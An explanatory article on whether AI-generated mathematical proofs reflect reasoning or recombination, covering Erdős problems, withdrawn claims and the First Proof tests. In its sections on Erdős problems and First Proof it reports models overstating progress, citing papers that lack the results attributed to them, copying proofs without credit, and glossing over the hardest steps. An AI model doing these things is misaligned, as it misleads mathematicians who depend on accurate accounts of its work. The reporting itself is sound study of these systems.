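# Do AI-written mathematical proofs show reasoning, or do they recombine known results? The evidence, and the proofs that were withdrawn

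## What a proof is built from, and what is being asked about AI proofs

A mathematical proof is an argument that leads, step by step, from statements mathematicians already accept to a statement they want to establish. Since 2025, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have produced proofs of statements that people had failed to prove for years or decades. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these proofs are evidence that the models reason or are skilled assemblies of results already in the literature. Human mathematicians also assemble most of a proof from earlier work, so the dispute is hard to follow without some idea of what ordinary proofs consist of.

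A theorem is a statement that someone has proved; until then it is a conjecture. In principle every proof goes back to axioms, the statements that a theory takes as its starting point, but hardly anyone goes back that far. Mathematicians cite theorems from the literature and prove lemmas on the way to the main result. A lemma differs from a theorem only in its purpose, which is to serve as a step towards proving a larger statement.

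Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, mapped the citations in the standard English edition of Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook of about 300 BC. They found 1,889 citations for 465 propositions. Only 13% go to definitions and axioms, and the rest go to propositions that Euclid had proved earlier in the book.

Modern mathematics has the same structure on a much larger scale. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts 308,129 entries in it and 8.4 million dependencies between them. Most of these dependencies are trivial. The second most cited entry is the fact that a thing equals itself, while the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classic of number theory, is not in the top hundred. Citation counts therefore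 show what a proof depends on, but very little about which step contained the main idea.

### A worked example: primes of the form 4k + 3

Every prime number except 2 is odd, so it leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Primes that leave 3, such as 3, 7, 11, 19 and 23, have the form 4k + 3 for some whole number k. The theorem is that there are infinitely many primes of this form. Its proof needs one old idea and one fact about remainders.

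The old idea is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply together all the primes in a finite list and add 1, the new number leaves remainder 1 when divided by any prime in the list, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the new number must have one that is missing from the list, which means no finite list contains every prime.

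The fact about remainders is a lemma: if two numbers each leave remainder 1 on division by 4, so does their product. Its proof is one line of algebra, (4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1. Repeating the argument shows that the same holds for a product of any number of such factors.

Euclid's proof does not work unchanged for primes of the form 4k + 3. Multiplying the primes 3, 7 and 11 and adding 1, as he does, gives 231 + 1 = 232 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 29, and neither 2 nor 29 has the form 4k + 3. Instead, let P be the product of a finite list of 4k + 3 primes, and let N = 4P − 1.

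1. N leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, since 4P − 1 = 4(P − 1) + 3.
2. N is odd, so each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3.
3. If they all left remainder 1, the lemma would force N to leave remainder 1 as well. It leaves 3, so at least one prime factor, q, has the form 4k + 3.
4. The prime q is not in the list. Every prime in the list divides 4P, and a number that divides both 4P and 4P − 1 would have to divide their difference, which is 1.

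So every finite list of such primes leaves one out, and the theorem follows. For 3, 7 and 11, the recipe gives N = 923 = 13 × 71. The factor 13 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but 71 = 4 × 17 + 3 is a prime of the right form that was not in the list.

For someone who starts out with Euclid's proof and school arithmetic, the parts sort as follows.

| Part of the proof | Where it comes from | Label |
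|---|---|---|
| Build a number that no prime in the list divides, then take a prime factor of it | Euclid | Retrieved |
| Products of numbers with remainder 1 have remainder 1 | Elementary arithmetic | Retrieved |
| Use the remainder fact to force a factor of the form 4k + 3 out of Euclid's construction | Neither source alone | Recombined |
| Choose 4P − 1 in place of P + 1 | Not in Euclid | New, though a small step |

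The last label depends on the date. Conrad's *Square Patterns and Infinitely Many Primes* traces the argument to V. A. Lebesgue in 1856. A student who writes it down today is retrieving all of it. Lebesgue's argument was new in 1856, but the theorem was already known, because Dirichlet had proved a much more general one in 1837 by much harder means.

It is also easy to misjudge how widely a method applies. For primes of the form 4k + 1, the obvious imitation is N = 4P + 1, but it fails when the list contains only 5, because N is then 21 = 3 × 7 and both factors leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Conrad's proof for this case uses (2P)² + 1 and a deeper fact about which primes can divide a square plus one. This theorem needs that extra idea even though it looks very similar to the other one, where a small adjustment is enough.

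### Retrieval, recombination and new devices

Retrieval means producing a proof or answer that already exists in the literature or in the model's training data. Recombination means proving something new by combining known lemmas and methods. A lemma, construction or method used in a proof is a new device if nobody finds an earlier source for it. It stops counting as new if someone later finds it in an older paper.

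These are degrees on one scale, and real cases fall between them. A case near the bottom of the scale comes from *First Proof*, a test using unpublished research problems supplied by mathematicians. According to *Beyond Correctness* (2026), some systems in its second batch solved a problem by translating an existing proof line by line, down to the notation, without citing it. The problem was new, so the systems did more than look up an answer, but what they did was still very close to copying.

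At higher levels, whether a step counts as recombination depends partly on who is judging. Das and Banerjee (2026), in *Proof Perplexity*, point out that one reader may dismiss a step as mere recombination while another calls it non-trivial because no human had seen the connection. Both can have a point, as with Paul Erdős's question about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) recounts that people who had tried the problem began by translating it into probability, whereas ChatGPT solved it in its original terms, using a strategy that surprised specialists. Castelvecchi also reports that, as of May 2026, AI systems were mostly reusing techniques from the existing literature.

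A model may prove a well-known theorem differently from the standard proof. In the Euclid experiment, Li and colleagues had three models re-prove all 465 propositions without showing them Euclid's proofs. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and axioms, three times the human share. Claude Fable 5.1 took a different route from Euclid's in 7% of its proofs, Claude Opus 4.6 in about 27% and GPT-6 Astra in 35%. The *Elements* was almost certainly in the models' training data, so the experiment cannot show that they would have found the theorems unaided, but it does count against the idea that they were simply reciting the book.

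### How a language model comes to write a proof

A language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). The probabilities come from training on an enormous body of text, which includes textbooks, papers and forum discussions of mathematics. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, stress that this stage of training teaches a model to simulate the patterns of reasoning in human writing rather than to reason as such.

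Developers then add reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this works best when a program can check the result, and in mathematics it can often compare a final answer with the correct one. But an invalid argument that happens to reach the correct answer still gets full marks. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that models trained in this way still often write invalid proofs. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to grade whole proofs and used its grades as the score. Both scoring methods reward success whether or not the attempt resembles anything in the training text, so describing these models as pure imitators fits the first stage of training better than the whole process.

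Given a problem, the trained model usually generates a long stretch of working before it answers, trying approaches and abandoning some. Many systems also run several copies of a model as agents with separate jobs. In Rethlas, one of the systems that Liu describes, one agent writes a candidate proof and another checks it without having seen the working. They repeat this until the second agent finds no errors or gaps. On a problem in algebra, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, running on GPT-5.5, reached a correct one in 44 minutes. The writing agent can search the literature as it goes, so retrieval can happen while the system is working as well as through training. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives spoke of roughly 10,000 agents and a cost in the "millions of dollars" for a proof about the equations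 of fluid motion.

### Two senses of "reasoning"

People who ask whether AI proofs show reasoning may be asking about the text (the product) or about how the system generated it (the process). In the product sense, a proof shows reasoning if its text is a valid chain of steps to a conclusion that was not already available. In the process sense, it shows reasoning if the system worked through such steps to reach it, whatever the final text looks like.

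The product sense is strict. It excludes a student who recites Lebesgue's proof and, taken literally, it excludes Lebesgue too, since Dirichlet had already established the conclusion. It is strict in order to set aside every case that copying could explain. A proof that fails the test may still have come from reasoning, but it is poor evidence of it. A system might also satisfy the other sense but not this one, by working through a problem step by step and then making a sign error that invalidates the result.

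Most sceptics question the process by which a model produces a proof. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, treats a model as a statistical rule that maps a context to probabilities for the next token. On that view, output that looks like reasoning reflects regularities in the rule and is not guaranteed to be logically consistent. Human mathematicians' reasoning has no such guarantee either. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further, arguing that no amount of generated text can play the part that reasoning about mathematics plays for people. This argument is meant to hold even for a perfectly sound AI proof, so it does not address reasoning in the product sense.

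Asperti and colleagues pose a version of the process question that researchers could in principle test. They ask whether a model internally keeps and updates a record of what it has assumed, what it has shown and what remains to be proved. A model's success with proof-checking software is weak evidence that it does, because the software often keeps that record and feeds it back to the model after each step. There is also no agreed human standard to measure models against. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Castelvecchi that "we don't know what makes a human mathematician good at math".

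### Four questions to put to each case

A finished proof is direct evidence only about the product. Even assessing the product requires asking whether the proof is correct, whether the result was already known, how much of the argument was already known, and how much humans contributed.

Correctness comes first because the other questions have little point if the proof is false. Experts can read the argument, or someone can translate it into Lean and let a computer check it. Reading is slow, and Liu warns that AI systems write just as fluently when they are wrong. Another model can help check a proof, but it can also miss errors. Three leading systems went through twelve rounds of review on a number theory proof without finding an error that OSVerify then found. Liu presents OSVerify, a checking agent, as one of his group's systems. Errors that surface after publication are one reason authors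 withdraw their claims.

A literature search can miss a known result because mathematicians state the same fact in many ways and in many places. Liu gives the example of Erdős problem 397, for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof in January 2026. The problem turned out to be a question from the 2012 test that selects China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. As Dirichlet and Lebesgue show, whether the theorem was known and whether the proof was known are separate questions.

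A previously unknown result can have an entirely familiar proof, so the originality of the argument has to be checked separately, lemma by lemma. *QED* (2026), which describes an open-source proving system, skips this step. It argues that the system's proofs are original because the problems were open and experts had only recently proposed them. This shows that nobody had published the theorems, but the proofs could still be recombinations of known arguments throughout. One design choice in the system is more helpful: the prover must label the step it considers original and give the most detail there, so a sceptical reader at least knows where to start searching.

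The human share is the hardest of the four to determine. When Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT on a question about an optimisation method from 1983, it kept giving him incorrect proofs. He checked each attempt, kept the correct parts and fed them back, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, and after several days he had a proof. For Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues, a Google system proved a simple case so clearly that they saw how the general argument should go. They sketched it and the system filled in the details. Vakil said he could not tell whose idea it was. OpenAI claims much more for its model in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, where it credits the model with the mathematical arguments and says its staff only helped with the manuscripts and the Lean versions.

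A single percentage will not capture these differences. *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026), a paper written with the help of an AI system called Co-Scientist, does not use an estimate that about 80% of the useful content came from the AI, because such figures are subjective. Instead, it includes a table that attributes each component of the paper to the system, the human mathematician or both. Google DeepMind (2026) likewise proposes rating the AI's contribution separately from the significance of the result, so that a minor theorem that an AI found without human help is not mistaken for a major one.

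People also choose which problems to try and which attempts to publish. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". One good proof shows that a system can succeed, but nobody can say how often it does without a count of the failures.

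## Ten Erdős problems "solved" by finding old papers: the withdrawn claim of October 2025

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left well over a thousand questions in his letters and papers. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website, at first for his own use. Each problem has a page with a status such as "open" or "solved". According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom hoped that modern methods would solve the obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones.

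In mid-October 2025 Mark Sellke, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made "significant partial progress" on eleven more, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

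Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and he had not known about them. Weil deleted the post. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The papers were real and did settle the problems, so the error was in calling the problems "unsolved", not in the proofs. Marcus points out in *Erdosgate* that part of the trouble was that readers took "found a solution" to mean that the model had worked one out.

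### What GPT-5 had done

The searches began with problem 339, which is about writing whole numbers as sums of members of a fixed set. Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed it in a 100-page paper with many other problems and roughly 700 citations, so a person looking for the answer would have had to sift through hundreds of papers. GPT-5 Pro found the answer on the first query, from a screenshot of the problem's page. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies from OpenAI, says the team then gave the model other problems and told it to search the internet for a solution despite the "open" label. The references were mostly accurate, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress.

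Some of the papers were hard to recognise as answers. Problem 1043 asks whether a certain region defined by a polynomial always has a narrow enough shadow in some direction. Christian Pommerenke settled it in 1961 in a side comment between two theorems, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper he had written in German. The paper that settles problem 515 never mentions Erdős or his question. It proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary. To see the connection, a reader has to know that the logarithm of the function in Erdős's question belongs to the class of functions the paper studies.

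For problem 750, GPT-5 added an easy deduction that was not in the paper it found and that nobody had prompted it to make. The problem is to find a network (a graph) of a certain kind in which every piece with m points contains nearly m/2 points with no links among them. The published theorem gives a graph in which nearly all of the m points in each piece split into two groups, with no links inside either group. GPT-5 noted that the larger group must contain at least half of those points, which solves the problem.

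Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". That is a little harsh as a description of the search for problem 750, but it fairly describes where the mathematics came from. None of these cases is evidence that GPT-5 could have solved the problems without the papers.

### What "open" meant on the website

Bloom explained that "open" meant he personally did not know of a paper with a solution. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rough definition from earlier work, under which a problem is open if at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. For a famous conjecture, that would mean nearly the same as "unsolved", because specialists would know if someone had proved it, but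 many Erdős problems have no such specialists. Even before the October searches, some entries had changed from "open" to "solved" because someone noticed an old proof. Quanta Magazine counts 111 changes to "solved" from the start of 2024 to August 2025, including some for problems solved years earlier.

The same goes for the claim that a problem had been "open for decades", since an Erdős problem's age is weak evidence of how hard anyone tried to solve it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that the problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that nobody had seriously studied many of the easier ones.

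### A remark from 1981: problem 1089

Aletheia, an agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, produced a proof for Problem 1089 in a December 2025 run. The problem was not one of the ten in Weil's earlier post. The proof is short enough to follow, and it shows how hard it can be to tell a retrieved answer from a new one.

In 1975 Erdős asked about g(n), the smallest number such that any g(n) points in d-dimensional space have at least n different distances between them. In the plane, the five corners of a regular pentagon have only two different distances between them, the side and the diagonal. Any six points have at least three, so g(3) = 6 when d = 2. Erdős asked whether g(n) divided by dⁿ⁻¹ approaches a limit as d grows.

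For n = 3, this reduces to the size of the largest set of points with only two distances between them. Aletheia's argument gives upper and lower bounds on that size.

1. Take every string of d + 1 digits that has two 1s and otherwise 0s, and treat each string as a point. There are d(d + 1)/2 of them. Any two differ in either two or four places, so they are √2 or 2 apart. The digits of each string add up to 2, which puts all the points in one flat d-dimensional slice of the larger space.
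2. A theorem that Bannai, Bannai and Stanton published in 1983 says that a set with at most two distances in d dimensions has at most (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 points.
3. The number g(3) is one more than the size of the largest such set, so it lies between d(d + 1)/2 + 1 and (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 + 1. Divided by d², both bounds approach 1/2.

The same argument for general n, with n − 1 ones in each string, gives the limit 1/(n − 1)!.

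Aletheia cited the 1983 theorem. Experts working with Feng and colleagues later found that Bannai and Bannai had already answered the full question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realising that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia's log mentions the 1983 sequel many times but shows no sign that the system opened the 1981 paper. The team therefore filed the solution as an independent rediscovery, but added that "subconscious" plagiarism was very likely, meaning that the model had absorbed the result in training and reproduced it without attribution. The log cannot rule this out, because it only covers what the system did while working on the problem.

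### A public record of AI results

After the October claim, interest in Bloom's list rose sharply, and Tao set up a public wiki to track what AI systems had contributed to the problems. Such a record has to distinguish several kinds of outcome. Feng and colleagues define four and sort the 13 useful results from Aletheia's run as follows.

| Outcome | What the system did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
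| Literature found | Located a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |
| Known result rediscovered | Wrote a correct solution, and people later found one in print | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Partial solution | Gave the first known answer to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Full solution | Gave the first known solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 |

As of early February 2026, Feng and colleagues listed eight full and two partial solutions that AI had found autonomously, counting all systems. The full solutions vary a great deal in originality. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from a published theorem, while the one to problem 1051 seemed to the team slightly non-trivial and not directly inspired by any earlier human argument.

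Later totals cover Bloom's whole database and do not separate AI's work from the rest. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts 576 resolved problems and 645 unresolved ones on 17 October 2026. The resolved total had grown by 224 since the first snapshot in September 2025, but 54 of those problems were already resolved when Bloom added them to the list. Some entries also lost their resolved status, three in October 2025 and three more in December.

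The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a separate database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, in which one to two percent of AI attempts succeeded, mostly on easier problems. Google DeepMind's figures are similar. Aletheia attempted 700 problems and returned 212 answers that its own checker marked as potentially correct. Of the 200 that people could clearly judge, 137 were fundamentally wrong, 50 were correct only for a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and the remaining 13 are the ones in the table.

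### Problems 728 and 729

Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began putting Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They learned to make a problem sound easier than it was, because the model made no progress when told that nobody knew the answer. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, believing this was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved autonomously. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

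Their next candidate was problem 728, which asks how large k = a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × k!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. For example, a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6 give k = 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 does divide 6! × 2! = 1,440. The proof, which Sothanaphan (2026) explains in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, shows that k can be as large as any chosen multiple of log n for infinitely many n, with a and b both well below n.

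1. Set n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition then says that the number of ways to choose k things from m + k divides the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. In the example m is 3 and k is 2, and 10 divides 20.
2. Check this one prime at a time. By a classical theorem of Kummer, the power of a prime p in the second number is the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. In binary, 3 + 3 is 11 + 11 = 110, with two carries, and 20 = 2² × 5.
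3. Primes above 2k cause no trouble. For the smaller ones, look for an m with many large digits in base p, since each of these forces a carry. Also make sure that none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p.
4. Count the values of m between M and 2M that fail for at least one prime. When M is large enough, there are fewer failures than candidates, so at least one m works for every prime at once.

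The solution is usually dated to 4 January 2026, when Barreto announced a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had turned it into Lean. But the website's statement of the problem was vague, and people on its forum decided that Barreto had proved only a partial result. He asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the version they had settled on, and Aristotle produced a Lean proof of that version on 6 January. Tao vouched that the AI systems had worked autonomously.

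A forum user called KoishiChan, who had often found older proofs of supposedly new AI results, then searched the literature and found no earlier solution. This search made 728 the first Erdős problem that the site's community regarded as fully solved by AI. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that nobody had yet found an earlier solution.

The method was much less new than the result. Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem and the near-random behaviour of digits on closely related questions in 2015. The AI proof lets k grow with n, whereas Pomerance had kept it fixed, and it works with a more complicated divisor. When forum members asked him about the proof, Pomerance replied on 11 January that a modification of his own argument should give a similar result, using a lemma identical to one in the AI proof. He then wrote up the modified argument. The proof of Problem 728 looks like recombination,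 with a modest extension of a known method.

The AI's autonomous solution to Problem 729 followed on 10 January. This problem leaves out the helpful factor k! and asks for divisibility only up to small primes. People then noticed that a modified version of the argument for 728 was enough to solve it. Feng and colleagues still counted both solutions among the new results in February, although their co-author Barreto stressed how closely the arguments followed earlier human work.

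### Why a correct proof can lose its claim to be new

A single old paper can refute the claim that a proof is new, even if the proof is correct. This happened repeatedly to Feng and colleagues, who at one stage counted nine new autonomous solutions. The count fell as they searched the literature, again when they showed the solutions to outside experts, and again after they published their paper, ending at four. Every reduction came from checking the solutions against the literature, and none came from a mathematical error.

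An AI solution to a problem that had already been solved can still count as a result if its proof is new. After an AI solution to problem 281 appeared, people found the result in the existing literature, but with a different proof. Feng and colleagues therefore kept the problem in their list of autonomous solutions.

A Lean check cannot detect an earlier proof, because it tests only whether a proof is valid. Asking the model is also unreliable. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe giving GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted exactly the same proof nearly three years earlier. When they gave GPT-5 Pro the question in a fresh conversation, its response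 cited Alon's paper.

The best available check that an AI solution is new is a thorough literature search that finds no earlier one. Bloom, Tao and others now note on the problem pages when an AI search has found nothing, which makes an earlier published solution less likely but doesn't rule it out. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had already found all the AI solutions that still have no known source, perhaps as special cases of broader theorems, and never published them because they seemed too minor. That explanation is much less likely for a famous problem such as the unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model settled in May 2026, because a human solution would have made news.

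## Tests built so that the answer cannot be looked up: First Proof and renamed axioms

A literature search can show that an earlier proof of an AI result is unlikely to exist, but it cannot rule out that the model had access to one. Mathematicians have more control if they choose the problem beforehand and its solution is not public, because the model cannot copy that solution.

Contamination is the presence of a test problem or its solution in a model's training data. It makes scores hard to interpret, because a model can appear to have worked out an answer it memorized. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) describes the older test sets of school and undergraduate problems as largely exposed to contamination. Web search during a test has much the same effect, even if the training data are uncontaminated.

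Test designers can use problems whose solutions have never been public, as First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, does. They can also disguise familiar problems so that memory is of little use. The Obfuscated Natural Number Game does this by replacing every name in basic arithmetic with a random string.

### The February 2026 round of First Proof

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* on 5 February, with encrypted answers. The mathematician who contributed each question had proved the answer in roughly five pages or less and had never put it online or presented it in a talk. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger papers in progress. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including systems that search the web, until the team published the answers on 13 February.

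Choosing the questions also risked contamination, because the team entered unpublished mathematics into Google and OpenAI models to test about twenty candidates. They opted out of sharing data for training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. They also dropped any question if a model found an existing answer they had not known about.

Work related to some of the questions was already public. Martin Hairer had once posted on his homepage a very short sketch of a proof for question 1. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found the sketch and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof. Question 9 was a close variant of a theorem that Joe Kileel, who wrote the question, had published with two colleagues in 2024.

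In the team's own trials, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, the best models then open to the public, solved only questions 9 and 10. Question 10 asked for a faster way to do a calculation on a large table of data with missing entries. The best AI answer needed less computation than Tammy Kolda's own because it used an idea she had not thought of, which she then found in an earlier paper through a web search. The two successes are therefore the weakest cases for anything beyond recombination, although the AI proof for question 9 did differ from Kileel's.

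In several failures, the models answered an easier question than the one asked. Lauren Williams asked for a random process that settles into a particular distribution, and she ruled out processes whose steps use the formula for that distribution. Some answers gave a standard recipe that works for any distribution because it uses the formula. Others replaced her problem with a related one that she and two co-authors had already solved.

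OpenAI and Google did better with systems that the public could not use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six of the company's ten attempts had a high chance of being correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). A week later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five: problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. The company had initially believed its proof for problem 2 but considered it incorrect after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

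Problem 2 is easy to get wrong, as the commentary shows. Paul Nelson asked whether a single function W works for every member of an infinite family. If W may change from one member to the next, the question is much easier and the answer is well known. Some of the public models' attempts proved only this easier version. The best attempt picked a suitable W, but then relied on a supposedly standard result that is never true in the form the model stated.

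*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by March OpenAI had solved five of the ten problems and Google's Aletheia six, though experts still disagreed about one of Aletheia's six. Together, the two systems had at least partially solved as many as eight. Amateurs and mathematicians who linked public models into networks solved only one problem beyond the two that the team had seen solved.

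Nobody could tell how much of the companies' results was the AI's own work. OpenAI's staff suggested that the model retry strategies that looked fruitful, asked it to expand parts of proofs after hearing from experts, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. Google said that no human had intervened, but the organisers could not check this. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check. Mohammed Abouzaid told Howlett that the correct ones he had seen "have the flavor of 19th-century mathematics".

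### Stricter rules in June

For the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system had to use models that the public could access. It received ten new problems and had 24 hours, with no further human input. The organisers published the logs, code and costs along with the answers.

The organisers also took more care to prevent leaks. Contributors could discuss their problems with an AI only through a service that stored nothing. After preliminary tests, the organisers discarded two candidate problems. A model immediately reduced one to a published result, and a model's search on the other found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. The models in those tests solved none of the ten remaining problems. The final scores therefore cover only problems that several strong models had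 already failed to solve, and models might well score higher on a random sample of research lemmas.

Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. At least two of them read each answer and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", even if its citations were poor. A pass meant one of the top two ratings, so it is evidence that the mathematics is sound but not that the proof is original.

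ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, had the best score, 6 out of 10. It used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro for most of its work and other companies' models as advisers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own passed five, as did a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Princeton's system passed one. ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept failing. ChatGPT on its own solved that problem, so the organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it too. ProofCouncil's run cost $3,186, and ChatGPT's cost $117.

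The public-access rule excluded some of the strongest systems, including Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The June score of 6 therefore measured systems people could buy that month, and was probably lower than the companies' internal systems could have achieved.

### One problem and one failed proof

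Problem 3 can be restated as a question about voting. Suppose each shareholder of a company independently votes yes with probability p. For which values of p do the yes voters hold at least a fraction p of the shares with probability at least p, no matter how the shares are divided?

Small examples rule out many values of p. If two people hold half the shares each and p lies between 1/2 and 1, both must vote yes, which has probability p², less than p. If three people hold a third each and p lies between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two must vote yes, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. This is also less than p; for p = 0.4, it is 0.352. Only 1/2, 1 and the values up to 1/3 remain. The values 1/2 and 1 are easy to confirm, so the hard part is the range up to 1/3.

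Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, had noticed a link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old. According to the conjecture, if n numbers add up to zero or more and n is at least 4k, then at least a fraction k/n of all the groups of k of those numbers also add up to zero or more.

If we subtract the average holding, 1/n, from each of n shareholders' shares, the results add up to zero. A group of k people then has a total of zero or more exactly when it holds at least k/n of the shares. So, according to the conjecture, a randomly chosen group of k holds at least k/n of the shares with probability at least k/n. This is the voting inequality for p = k/n, except that the number of yes votes is fixed in advance. Milojević and Sudakov handle this difference with a coupling argument, which compares two random experiments by running them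 side by side. Mathematicians have proved only weaker forms of the conjecture, and the one Milojević and Sudakov used settles the question for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that covering everything up to 1/3 may be about as hard as the conjecture itself.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro nevertheless submitted a proof for the whole range up to 1/3. It has three parts.

1. A comparison lemma reduces unequal shareholdings to averages of cases in which all the holdings are equal.
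2. An estimate handles the equal cases.
3. A short argument combines the two and gives the inequality.

The third part appears to be correct. The model cited papers for the other two, but those papers contain neither result, and the model gave no derivation. The referees noted that even a slightly weaker comparison lemma would imply a version of Csóka's conjecture, which is open and probably at least as hard as the one Milojević and Sudakov had used. Both referees rejected the proof, which had cited a reference for the entire difficulty of the problem instead of resolving it. The Los Angeles system's proof relied on similar lemmas, and the referees constructed a counterexample to its comparison lemma.

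ProofCouncil passed with a more modest answer. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k, for any whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The second family appeared to be new. The proof's main tool was an instance of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture in slightly different notation, but the system did not recognise it and so missed the published theorem that covers very small p. The system produced apparently new mathematics but failed at retrieval, which is the reverse of what critics of these models usually describe.

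ChatGPT's attempt at problem 4, from geometry, contained a cruder form of the same error. It quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but the paper contains no such theorem. The error on problem 5 was much subtler. The model cited a real result as holding for every starting point when it holds only for almost every one, and getting from almost every point to every point was the hard part of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI solutions often worked through routine steps in detail and then passed over the hardest step, which can make an incomplete proof read like careful reasoning for pages.

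### How close the solved problems were to published work

A system cannot copy an unpublished solution, but it can still adapt the proof of a similar theorem, as happened in June with problem 2. Richard Schwartz had recently solved a famous question about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof he changed the setting so that his theorem would not apply directly. He predicted that an AI would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate its argument to the new setting. Three systems passed, all by translating his argument, which is the uncredited near-copying that *Beyond Correctness* describes.

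ProofCouncil's solution contained near-copying, but one part of it surprised the referees. The problem also requires an explicit construction that comes as close as you like to the shortest possible strip, and the system built one from six triangles.

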